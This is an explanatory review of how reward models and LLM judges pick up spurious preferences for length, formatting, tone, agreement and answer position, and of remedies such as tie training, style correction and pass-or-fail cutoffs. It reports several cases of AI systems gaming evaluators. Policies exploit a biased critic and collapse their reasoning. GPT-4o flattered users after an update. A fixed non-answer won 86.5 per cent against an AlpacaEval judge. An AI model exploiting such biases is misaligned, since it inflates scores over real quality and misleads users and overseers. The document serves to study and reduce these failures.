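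In these collections, the longer answer was preferred only slightly more often than the shorter one, in 56 per cent of pairs on WebGPT, 60 per cent on Stack and 63 per cent on RLCD. Yet among answers to the same WebGPT question, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, explain how a weak pattern in the data turns into a lasting preference. They analyse DPO for a policy whose implicit score is a weighted sum of features. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, so the same algebra applies to a simple reward model with

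score = w_q × quality + w_l × length

Length here is a spurious feature, meaning that it can accompany quality but does not make an answer better. For each training pair, take the preferred answer's quality and length and subtract the rejected answer's. Let m_q and m_l be the average differences, and let r be the average product of the two differences, which measures how far they go together. If we choose units in which the average squared difference is 1 for both features, and the scores stay small, the weight on length settles at

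w_l = 2(m_l − r × m_q) / (1 − r²)

Two mechanisms can make this weight differ from zero. The first is a mean difference in the spurious feature, length. If preferred answers are longer on average, m_l is positive and the first training step raises the weight on length. The second is leakage, in which the correlation between length and quality shifts some weight from quality to length.

Suppose m_q is 0.2, m_l is 0.1 and r is 0.3. The weight on length is then 2 × (0.1 − 0.06) / 0.91, or about 0.09, compared with 0.37 on quality. If a developer balances the pairs so that m_l is zero and the other numbers stay the same, the weight on length becomes −0.13, and the reward model penalises length. This may be why balancing gave Singhal and colleagues' reward models slightly negative correlations with length on WebGPT and Stack.

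The two effects can also cancel. With m_l at 0.06, the weight on length is exactly zero. This happens when people judge only by quality and the average difference in length is proportional to the difference in quality. Moya and colleagues prove that the weight is "generically" nonzero, which allows this exception. So a correlation between length and quality does not by itself make a reward model favour length.

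Two common conditions upset the balance. People may like long answers for their own sake, which raises m_l, or the reward model may measure quality poorly. In the balanced example, adding noise as large as the quality differences to the model's measure of quality raises the weight on length from zero to 0.06, because length now supplies information that the noisy measure lacks. Singhal and colleagues' training records fit this account. Their reward models had low confidence on most pairs, and their confident predictions, right or wrong, usually favoured the longer answer.

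### More data of the same kind

The formula for w_l depends on averages over the source of the data, not on the number of pairs. Collecting more pairs from the same source gives a more precise estimate of those averages but doesn't change them. Moya and colleagues prove that a model's error when conditions change therefore has two parts. The part caused by a limited sample shrinks as the developer collects more pairs, but the part caused by the weight on spurious features remains.

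They tested this on a small neural network, reversing the correlation between the spurious features and quality after training. The network ranked about 25 per cent of pairs correctly, far below chance, and its accuracy hardly changed as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

This is consistent with Aouad and colleagues' finding that more comparisons raise the achievable gain, because their comparisons all came from the gold model that later measured success. But if people choose long answers because they are long, a reward model trained on more of their choices will learn that preference more accurately.

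### Pairs of equally good answers

Moya and colleagues propose tie training to fix this. The developer adds pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in length or other spurious features, and picks the "preferred" answer in each pair at random. The loss function stays the same.

If the reward model scores one answer of a tied pair d points above the other, its average loss over the two possible labels is

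−½ [ln P(d) + ln P(−d)], where P(d) is the Bradley-Terry probability for a score difference of d

This is 0.69 when d is zero and 1.13 when d is 2 or −2. A confident wrong prediction raises the loss more than a confident right one lowers it, so training pushes the two scores together. Since the answers differ in length but not in quality, training can do this only by reducing the weight on length.

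In the simplest case, if a quarter of the training pairs are ties with length differences as large as those in the other pairs, the weight on length falls to at most 75 per cent of its former size. If the average squared length difference in the ties is five times that in the other pairs, the weight falls to at most 37.5 per cent. The training set still needs ordinary pairs, because ties contain no evidence that quality is desirable.

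In the small neural network, making a quarter of the pairs ties raised accuracy under the reversed correlation from about 25 to 70 per cent. The researchers also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters, to recommend one of two invented hotels. The better hotel depended on features such as price, distance and star rating. During training, irrelevant details such as the size of the lobby almost always pointed to the better hotel as well. After ordinary training, the model was 92 per cent accurate when this pattern held, 74 per cent when the details varied at random and 64 per cent when they pointed to the worse hotel. When the training data also included ties with large differences in those details, the figures were 92, 83 and 87 per cent.

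Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show in *Selective Tie Learning* that a tie has no effect if the model already scores its two answers equally, and that its effect grows with the difference between the scores. They therefore choose the ties on which the model's scores differ most. In a version of the hotel task, accuracy under the reversed correlation was 92 per cent with 500 ties chosen this way and 75 per cent with 500 random ties.

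Tie training depends on knowing when two answers are equally good, which is hard. The researchers could build exact or near ties because they had invented the hotels. A rater who treats each unit of length as worth half a unit of quality will call a long, mediocre answer and a short, good one a tie, and training on such ties will preserve the preference for length. The researchers accept this limit in a discussion of *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the method. If the best available judgement is that an answer looks good after careful inspection, tie training can reduce reliance on what looks good at a glance, but it cannot correct errors that careful inspection misses.

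Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, use an LLM judge to find ties that already exist in the data. They taught a model new facts by training it to prefer reference answers to its own. In about two thirds of the pairs, the model's own answer was factually right and differed from the reference only in length and wording. Standard DPO would still train the model against that answer. Yamamoto and Kawahara reverse the label on these pairs and weight them so that their effect on style cancels that of the pairs that differ in fact. For example, if two pairs differ in fact and three differ only in style, each of the three gets a weight of 2/3, so the net effect on style is 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0. Their method improved accuracy where standard DPO did not. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and it assumes that the style difference is the same in every pair.

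### What best-of-16 selection gains

A simple model shows how much quality is lost when a reward model prefers longer answers. Suppose the quality q and length l of a policy's answers are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores an answer as q + bl, where b is the weight on length. The developer draws 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

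The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.766 on average. The score has a standard deviation of √(1 + b²), and the selected answer's advantage divides between quality and length:

gain in quality = 1.766 / √(1 + b²)

gain in length = 1.766 × b / √(1 + b²)

With b = 2, quality rises by 0.79 standard deviations and length by 1.58. If one standard deviation of length is 50 words, the chosen answer is on average 79 words longer than a typical one. Choosing from the same 16 answers without the length bias would have raised quality by 1.77 standard deviations.

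Reddy and Karmakar (2026) prove the general rule in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*: for normal distributions, the gain in quality equals the correlation between score and quality multiplied by the expected maximum. The correlation here is 1/√5, or 0.447, so the gain is again 0.447 × 1.766 = 0.79.

Extra length also takes time to read. If each unit of length costs the reader c units of quality, the net gain is

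1.766 × (1 − cb) / √(1 + b²)

With b = 2 and c = 0.5, the net gain is zero, so the reader is no better off than with a single random answer, even though the developer generated 16. In general, selection helps only if c × b is less than 1. With b = 3 and c still at 0.5, it leaves the reader 0.28 worse off. Drawing a thousand answers instead of 16 raises the expected maximum from 1.766 to about 3.24, which enlarges any gain or loss but doesn't change a net gain of zero.

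The same condition holds for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β. The policy that maximises the penalised score multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With normal distributions, this raises average quality by 1/β and average length by b/β, so the net gain is (1 − cb)/β. With β = 1, b = 2 and c = 0.5, quality rises by 1, length rises by 2 and the reader again gains nothing. A stronger penalty shrinks both changes by the same factor, so it can't turn a loss into a gain.

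The bias also wastes some of the KL budget. If the policy may move a KL distance K from its starting point, it gains √(2K) / √(1 + b²) in quality. Aouad and colleagues prove that √(2K) is the most any policy can gain in a similar model. With b = 2, the policy gains 45 per cent of that maximum.

### Why the score can rise while quality falls

In this model, more optimisation always increases the reader's net gain if c × b is below 1 and always reduces it if c × b is above 1. The model therefore cannot produce overoptimisation, in which the gold score peaks and then falls, as Gao and colleagues observed.

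Gao and colleagues explain why simple noise cannot produce the peak. Suppose the reward model's score is true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error. Expected quality then rises by a fixed fraction of any rise in the score. That fraction is the variance of quality divided by the variance of the score. In the length example with b = 2, it is 1/5, so raising the score by 5 points raises expected quality by 1. The other 4 points are error, but expected quality never falls. Because the gold scores did fall, they conclude that the errors must have had a different distribution or that something besides noise contributed.

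A peak appears if extra length does more harm the further an answer moves from the usual length. A second paragraph may be tolerable where a tenth is not. Suppose that the cost is 0.1 times the square of the change in average length, and again let b = 2. As the KL penalty weakens, the policy moves down this table:

| Gain in quality | Gain in length | Cost of length | Net gain | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
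| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| 1.25 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 6.25 |
| 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.50 | 0.00 | 12.5 |
| 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.60 | −0.60 | 15.0 |

The net gain peaks in the second row and has disappeared by the third, while the score keeps rising. The net gain curve has the same form that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-N selection, a linear gain minus a squared loss, but the similarity doesn't show that length caused the peak in their experiments.

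The researchers chose the form of their best-of-N curve from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it still predicted well when they tested it with up to 60,000. They also compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance, so in this experiment the more capable policy did not exploit the reward model sooner.

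Reddy and Karmakar reproduced the peak in a setting where a computer could measure the true score. The task was to find a short program that turned given inputs into given outputs. A simple learned evaluator scored programs by their length and the instructions they contained, without running them. The selected programs improved until the number of candidates reached about 512, then got worse, although the evaluator's scores kept rising. At 2,048 candidates, the selected programs produced the right output for 10 per cent of the inputs on average, compared with 83 per cent when the researchers selected programs by running them. In a larger set of possible programs, performance levelled off instead of falling, so a flawed evaluator does not always produce a decline, at least within the amount of selection they tried.

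### Correcting the score

The most direct remedy is to subtract points for length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested a length correction in DPO-style training, using GPT-4's choices as the true score. The correction changed the trade-off between KL distance and win rate but did not prevent overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. Smaller models and models with smaller KL budgets relied more on length.

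Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, correct the reward model instead. They add a penalty to its training loss that grows as its scores correlate more strongly with length, tone or any other feature the developer can measure. The resulting reward models were more accurate on comparisons unlike those in training, and policies trained on them relied less on the shortcuts.

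The method works only on shortcuts that the developer has listed. Removing all correlation with length can also penalize long answers too much. If quality q and length l have a correlation r, the score q + bl is uncorrelated with length only when b = −r. If r is 0.3, that score would rank a long answer below an equally good short one, so the developer has to choose how strongly to penalize length.

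Another approach is to keep retraining the reward model on what the policy now writes. In another of Reddy and Karmakar's experiments, reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model raised the scores that model gave, but performance measured by running the programs fell by 90 per cent. When they regularly updated the reward model with the results of running a tenth of the programs, measured performance ended up six times as high as with the fixed model. Unlike more data of the old kind, these examples reveal where the reward model's scores have gone wrong. For a question about history, however, someone would have to judge the new answers, and may also prefer long ones.

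### Cutting the score to pass or fail

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, limit how much a policy can gain from a bias that remains. Their evaluator is a critic, a network that predicts whether an attempt at a mathematics problem will be correct. Reinforcement learning algorithms often train a critic alongside the policy to make the updates less noisy. Li and colleagues instead trained one on about 560,000 attempts that a program had graded, froze it and used its predictions as the reward for a policy with 4 billion parameters.

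This critic tended to give shorter answers higher scores. When attempts at the same problem were all correct or all wrong, score and length had a correlation of −0.43. In an early run that used the raw score as the reward, the policy shortened its answers by 73 per cent within 100 training steps and largely stopped reasoning. Its accuracy on test problems fell by 17 percentage points, while the critic's average score rose far above the share of answers that were correct.

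The researchers then estimated the length bias separately among correct and incorrect answers and subtracted it from the score. The corrected score was still unsafe to maximise. With the fullest correction they tried, the policy's answers became 34 per cent longer. Its accuracy on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose to 29.2 per cent, compared with a peak of 25.0 for a policy trained on the marking program's verdicts, but then fell to 16.2. By then, it was stating its answer an average of 68 times per attempt, up from about twice at the start.

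The solution was to correct the score for length and then convert it to pass or fail. An answer earns 1 if its corrected score is above 0.5215 and 0 otherwise. A policy gains nothing by raising its score further above the cutoff, so it can exploit a small remaining bias much less. This rule gave the same result as the marking program for 93.4 per cent of a sample of 512 answers. In three training runs of more than 300 steps each, the average length stayed within 13 per cent of its starting value. In a run with the cutoff but no length correction, answers became 20 per cent shorter in 100 steps and accuracy fell by 4 points.

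Training on the pass-or-fail score was stable, but the policy did not reach the high peak seen in training on the continuous score. After 300 steps, it averaged 41.1 per cent on four sets of test questions, compared with 40.0 for the starting policy and 41.8 for one trained on the marking program's verdicts. These differences are small, so the experiment is better evidence that the cutoff prevents a collapse than that it helps the policy learn.

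The critic is also reliable only on answers like those it was trained on. When the researchers limited answers to 1,024 tokens, fewer than 1 per cent of attempts finished, and only 21 per cent of those the critic passed were correct.

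## Layout, tone and answers that ignore the question

A reward model corrected for length can still favour bold type, bullet points or a cheerful tone. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured such preferences in people, GPT-4 and several open reward models. A policy can easily exploit them, for example by adding bold type to an answer without improving its content.

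### The same answer with and without bold type

The researchers first examined about 50,000 existing votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The preferred answers more often contained bold type, lists, exclamation marks or an affirmative opening such as "Sure, here are". GPT-4 had similar but usually stronger preferences, and it also favoured emojis and links, which people did not. These counts can't show that layout caused the choices, because better answers may also be better laid out.

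For a cleaner test, the researchers removed each of these features from 200 answers and had each evaluator compare the versions with and without it. The table shows how often the evaluator chose the version with the feature, counting ties as half. An evaluator with no preference between the versions would score 50 per cent.

| Evaluator | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative opening |
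|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 | 85 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |

All five favoured bold type, but they differed on emojis. Training against Skywork-Critic would reward a policy for adding them, while training against FsfairX would reward it for leaving them out. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that other researchers retrained to remove several known biases. Layout was not among those biases, and the retraining strengthened the preference for lists.

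Layout can also outweigh small differences in content. Two answers correctly calculated that a 60-metre building casts a 148.5-metre shadow when the sun is 22 degrees above the horizon. GPT-4 preferred the answer with more formal mathematics until the researchers put parts of the other in bold.

### How a few biased pairs reach the policy

Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data it takes to produce such a preference. They removed the answers with lists from a set of comparisons and trained a reward model on the rest. It chose the version with a list 51 per cent of the time. They then added pairs of answers that differed only in having a list, always labelling the list as preferred. The figure rose to 71.5 per cent when these pairs made up 0.14 per cent of the data, at most about a hundred pairs, and to 77.5 per cent when they made up 0.7 per cent. The same experiment with bold type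 raised the preference from 57.5 per cent to 61 and then 88.

The Bradley-Terry loss may explain why so few pairs are enough. The two answers in an added pair have the same content, so only the list can separate their scores. If the list adds w points, the loss on that pair is ln(1 + e^(−w)), which is 0.69 when w is 0, 0.31 when w is 1 and 0.13 when w is 2. The loss keeps falling as w grows, and the rest of the data contains no lists that could lower w. A hundred biased pairs would probably matter less in a collection where good and bad answers both use lists.

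Deleting every pair that contained bold type or a list removed 57 per cent of the data and lowered the reward model's accuracy on difficult chat comparisons from 71.4 to 64.4 per cent. A better remedy was a reward model with separate outputs for quality and layout, trained with a penalty on quality scores that followed the layout. This cut the preference for bold type from 89 to 50.5 per cent and for lists from 92.5 to 53 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on the same comparisons.

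To see what a policy would do, the researchers used a reward model that they had biased towards both features. With best-of-N selection, the share of chosen answers containing bold type rose from 42.8 to 51.9 per cent as N grew, and the share containing lists rose from 57.1 to 64.4. Training had a larger effect on a second policy, which had hardly used bold type before:

| Policy | Answers with bold (%) | Answers with lists (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | School mathematics (%) | Programming (%) |
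|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4 | 27.0 | 10.2 | 76.9 | 63.4 |
| DPO, one round | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.4 | 79.4 | 63.4 |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 80.5 | 62.8 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.8 | 73.6 | 64.0 |

Both DPO policies trained on 60,000 questions. In the three-round version, the policy generated new answers after each round, so the reward model could reinforce habits learned in the previous round.

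The AlpacaEval benchmark uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with reference answers from GPT-4. The three-round policy's length-corrected win rate more than tripled, while its scores in mathematics and programming changed little. Its chat answers may have improved, but GPT-4 also favours bold type and lists, and the length correction doesn't remove that preference.

### Rankings by public vote

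Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) ranks models by visitors' votes. A visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula. If voters prefer longer or more heavily formatted answers, a model that writes them can gain rating points for its style.

In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a correction. If the models' ratings are a and b, the version that corrects only for length is

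P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + gz))), with z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The votes determine the ratings and the weight g together. Dividing by the total length means that a 20-token gap gives a z of 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. Suppose g is 0.6 and two equally strong models write 300 and 100 tokens. Then z is 0.5, and the longer answer wins 57 per cent of the time. The length term accounts for those extra wins, which would otherwise raise the rating of the model that wrote more.

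The full correction adds similar terms for headings, bold type and lists. When it was applied, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length had by far the largest effect. Like other corrections for length, the method can overcorrect when longer answers really are better.

In April 2025 a dispute over Meta's Llama 4 showed how much a developer could gain by tuning a model to please voters. Meta had entered a variant called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which reached second place on LMArena but differed from the model it released to the public. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clearer that the variant was customised for human preference. The site published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and tightened its rules. In Meta's defence, heise online's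 *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the rules had not specifically forbidden customised versions and that the name included the word "experimental". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said on a podcast, quoted by Willison (2025), that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could be near the top.

With the style correction applied, the variant fell from second to fifth place, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The released model ranked 32nd, according to a social media post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. If that is right, length and layout explain only a small part of the gap between the two models. The rest could come from better content or from cues that the correction did not measure.

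Tone is one such cue. Later that month Arena tried adding the number of emojis and a language model's rating of each answer's tone. The Llama 4 variant and Grok-3 dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time, and very negative answers beat them 54 per cent of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. As with length, a warm tone may accompany better answers, so these figures do not isolate its effect.

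### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

A policy can also please people by endorsing what they believe, even when it is false or unwise. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

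OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the ratings and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The account gives no figures for how much the ratings contributed, so it is evidence that they played a part, but not that they were the main cause.

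Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Their approval was weak evidence that the ratings had done no harm, because people who reward flattery with a thumbs-up are likely to reward it in a trial too. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision and began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

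### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimising a reward makes a policy agree more often with a user's false belief. Suppose the starting policy agrees with probability p and otherwise corrects the user. As in the length example, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β reweights answers by e^(score/β). Let m₁ be the average of that factor among agreeing answers and m₀ its average among correcting ones. The new probability of agreement is

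p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

The rate of agreement after training is higher than p whenever m₁ is greater than m₀. When p is 0.3 and β is 0.5, and agreeing answers all score 1 while correcting answers all score 0.5, agreement rises from 30 to 54 per cent. With the same β and scores, a policy that starts at 1 per cent rises only to 2.7 per cent. Training therefore adds much less agreement in a model that already knows the right answer and rarely gives in to the user.

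A few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose correcting answers still score 0.5, but nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 3, so agreeing answers average only 0.3. With a strong KL penalty (β = 10), agreement falls slightly, from 30 to 29.7 per cent. With a weak one (β = 1), it rises to 43 per cent, because the policy concentrates on the rare agreeing answers with the highest scores. A developer who checked for sycophancy after light training could miss the problem.

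The scores come from people's choices. When the Bradley-Terry formula fits those choices, agreeing answers score higher on average exactly when the average log-odds of preferring agreement to correction is positive. A majority for agreement is not enough, because firm rejections of glaring errors can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. For example, if people choose agreement 60 per cent of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, they choose it 54 per cent of the time overall, but the average log-odds is −0.09, so correction scores higher on average.

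One study tested how often public reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each question, the researchers generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions. As N grew, best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The same optimisation can therefore make a policy more truthful or more sycophantic, depending on which answers the reward model scores higher.

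Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting β × ln(m₁/m₀) from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief when m₁ is greater than m₀. In the first example, the penalty is 0.5, which cancels the difference in scores. They prove that the correction keeps agreement at its starting level while changing the trained policy as little as possible. They did not test it, and it requires a system that can recognise both agreement and false beliefs. A policy trained against such a system could learn to exploit its mistakes, for example by endorsing a belief too subtly for the system to detect.

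### Scoring an answer without the question

An evaluator can also give useful scores while making little use of the question. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied reward models that estimate whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. They used these models for best-of-N selection, then repeated the selection after deleting the problem or replacing it with a different one. The table shows the percentage of selected solutions that were correct, averaged over four sets of problems.

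| What the reward model read | Qwen policy, best of 16 | Llama policy, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Problem and solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| Solution only | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| Solution with the wrong problem | 65.4 | 24.0 |

When the reward model was not shown the problem, selection kept about 80 per cent of its benefit for the Qwen policy and 70 per cent for the Llama policy. The Llama result is more informative because selection could improve that policy's accuracy more. With a larger reward model, removing the problem reduced the Qwen policy's accuracy even less, from 67.4 to 67.2 per cent.

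Deleting the problem also changed the scores little, generally less than deleting parts of the solution did. Changing the numbers in the problem had a much larger effect, especially on school-level questions. So the scores did depend on the problem when it was included, and including the wrong problem eliminated the benefit of selection for the Llama policy. Xu and colleagues conclude that these reward models mainly judge whether the text is consistent.

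That can work well because a solution often repeats the numbers it needs. Suppose the task is to factor 391, but the policy misreads it and writes 319 = 11 × 29. The multiplication is right, so a reward model given only the solution would detect no error. One that is also given the problem could detect the changed number. Xu and colleagues did not train a policy against these scores, so their results don't show whether a policy trained that way would learn to replace hard problems with easier ones.

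A deliberate attack on an LLM judge produced a more extreme failure. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues gave the same fixed reply to every question in AlpacaEval 2.0. The reply answered none of them, yet its win rate was 86.5 per cent after the correction for length. The researchers designed it to fool the judge, so ordinary training might never produce it. But the result shows that a model can score highly on such a benchmark without answering any questions. A later section describes how some judges accept near-empty answers even when given the correct answer.

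### When layout is part of the answer

One could object that an evaluator that ignored layout and tone would miss part of what makes an answer good. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and a person in distress may need a kind reply. Li and colleagues grant that people care about how an answer is written as well as what it contains.

Comparing two versions of the same answer shows whether layout affects a choice, but not whether it should. To test that, one could give each reader one version at random and measure how well they use it. If readers make fewer mistakes with a recipe that has numbered steps, the numbering has improved the answer. If they only rate it more highly, they may like the layout, which is a legitimate preference, or they may have mistaken neatness for accuracy.

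Readers may prefer a neatly formatted answer because they take the layout as a sign of accuracy or because they value the layout itself. To tell which, an experimenter could ask readers to choose between a plain answer that factors 391 as 17 × 23 and a neatly formatted one that gives 13 × 31, and then point out that 13 × 31 is 403. Readers who switch to the plain answer had used the layout as a shortcut for accuracy. If readers still prefer the formatted version when they know that both answers are correct and have the same content, they value the layout itself. For personal advice, the facts that would change a reader's mind may emerge only weeks later, so a rating given right after the conversation can't replace this test.

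Benchmarks for reward models need comparisons of this kind too. Zhang and colleagues found that fewer than 2 per cent of pairs in any category of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, had bold type in only one answer. A high RewardBench score is therefore weak evidence that bold type does not affect a reward model's scores.

Arena still includes style in its rating formula in 2026, according to its *FAQ*, but it does not apply the same correction to every ranking. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the ranking of search-based answers returned to uncorrected scores by default because style affected votes differently there. In June 2026 the site added a ranking of AI agents based partly on what happens during use, such as whether people download the resulting files or ask the agent to try again. These signals are closer to a test of use than votes are, but they can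 also reward the wrong thing. One measured whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that got everything right the first time earned none. Arena changed the measure in September.

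## The order in which two answers are shown

The order in which a judge reads two answers is the clearest example of a fixed cue, one that the policy can't change. Many LLM judges favour the answer in the first or the second position, a tendency called position bias. A reward model scores each answer separately, so it can't favour a position, but it can learn from verdicts that the order has distorted.

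### The swap test

To measure position bias, researchers have the judge compare the same two answers twice, swapping their order the second time. A judge that picks the first answer shown both times has contradicted itself. The inconsistency rate is the share of pairs on which the judge picks a different answer after the swap. Studies that allow ties usually also count a pair as inconsistent if the judge declares a tie in one order and a winner in the other.

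Some of these failures happen by chance, since a language model can give different verdicts on the same prompt. A judge without position bias picks answer A, answer B or a tie with the same probabilities a, b and t in either order. If its two verdicts are independent, they agree with probability a² + b² + t², which is at least 1/3. Chance alone therefore can't make the verdicts inconsistent more than 67 per cent of the time, or more than 50 per cent if the judge has to pick a winner.

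### A quality lead plus a bonus

Suppose a judge gives the first answer a bonus p, and picks it whenever

(quality of first answer − quality of second answer) + p > 0

With p = 1, the result depends on how far apart the answers are:

| Lead of the better answer | Better answer comes first | Better answer comes second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so it wins | −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, so it loses |
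| 1.5 | 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, so it wins | −1.5 + 1 = −0.5, so it wins |

The judge picks the better answer only when its lead in quality is larger than the bonus for position. When the lead is smaller, the judge picks whichever answer is in the favored slot. If the developer shuffles the order, an answer that is better by 0.5, which is smaller than the bonus, wins half the time.

The inconsistency rate therefore depends on the answers as well as the judge. If answer quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, this judge fails the swap test on 52 per cent of pairs. If the standard deviation is 0.5, it fails on 84 per cent, even though its bonus is the same.

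Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found this pattern in real judges. They compared sets of six answers from six models of very different ability with sets of six answers from a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Inconsistency was about 200 per cent higher on the single-model sets. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent judgments on nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. Training usually involves this harder kind of comparison, because the competing answers come from one policy. Human judges were also inconsistent, at a rate that reached 33 per cent on complex tasks.

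### How large the effect is

In a separate check on 1,120 pairs, Feng and colleagues measured inconsistency rates of 25.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4 per cent for Qwen3-4B and 76.2 per cent for Llama3-8B. Llama3-8B's rate is above the 67 per cent ceiling, so chance can't explain it.

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) estimated the bonus an answer gets for being shown first. In its model, leaving ties aside, the log-odds that the first answer wins are its lead over the second answer plus this bonus. Suppose the log-odds in favour of answer A are 1.5 when A comes first and −0.5 when it comes second. A's lead is half the sum, 0.5, and the bonus is half the difference, 1. Both orders are needed because log-odds of 1.5 with A first could also come from a lead of 1.5 and no bonus.

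Three judges compared 1,000 pairs of news summaries in both orders. All three favoured the summary shown second, so the bonuses in the table are negative. The last column is calculated from the bonus and again excludes ties.

| Judge | Pairs with an order effect | Second slot both times | First slot both times | Bonus for the first slot | Chance of picking the second of two equal answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
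| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 68 | 38 | −0.22 | 55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 273 | 27 | −1.14 | 76 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 794 | 1 | −4.70 | 99 |

The prompt asked for a single letter, so these judges could not reason in writing before choosing. The method may also understate strong biases, since it estimated a bonus of 2.8 in a simulation where the researchers had set it to 4.0.

A judge that is nearly neutral on one task can be heavily biased on another. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested judges on long texts and counted only the pairs on which a judge picked the same slot in both orders. On creative writing, the rate ranged from 10.6 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 to 78.7 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the steadiest of the three judges on news summaries, had a rate of 62.0 per cent on creative writing. On medical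 reviews, rates ranged from 21.1 per cent for Qwen3-32B to 55.6 per cent for GPT-5.2. Letting Qwen3-32B reason before answering made it less consistent on both tasks and raised its rate on medical reviews to 37.8 per cent.

Answer order also affects more capable models. In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), eight judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. The most consistent judge failed the swap test on 24 per cent of pairs, and the average was 31 per cent. When answers are this similar, even a slight preference for one position can decide the verdict.

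### What order does to training

Suppose a judge with p = 1 compares each of a policy's answers with a reference answer, and the policy gets a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If the developer shuffles the order, an answer 0.5 points better than the reference wins half the time, and so does an answer 0.5 points worse. Both get the same average reward, so training does not favour the better one. Training can still teach the policy to avoid answers more than 1 point worse than the reference and to produce answers more than 1 point better.

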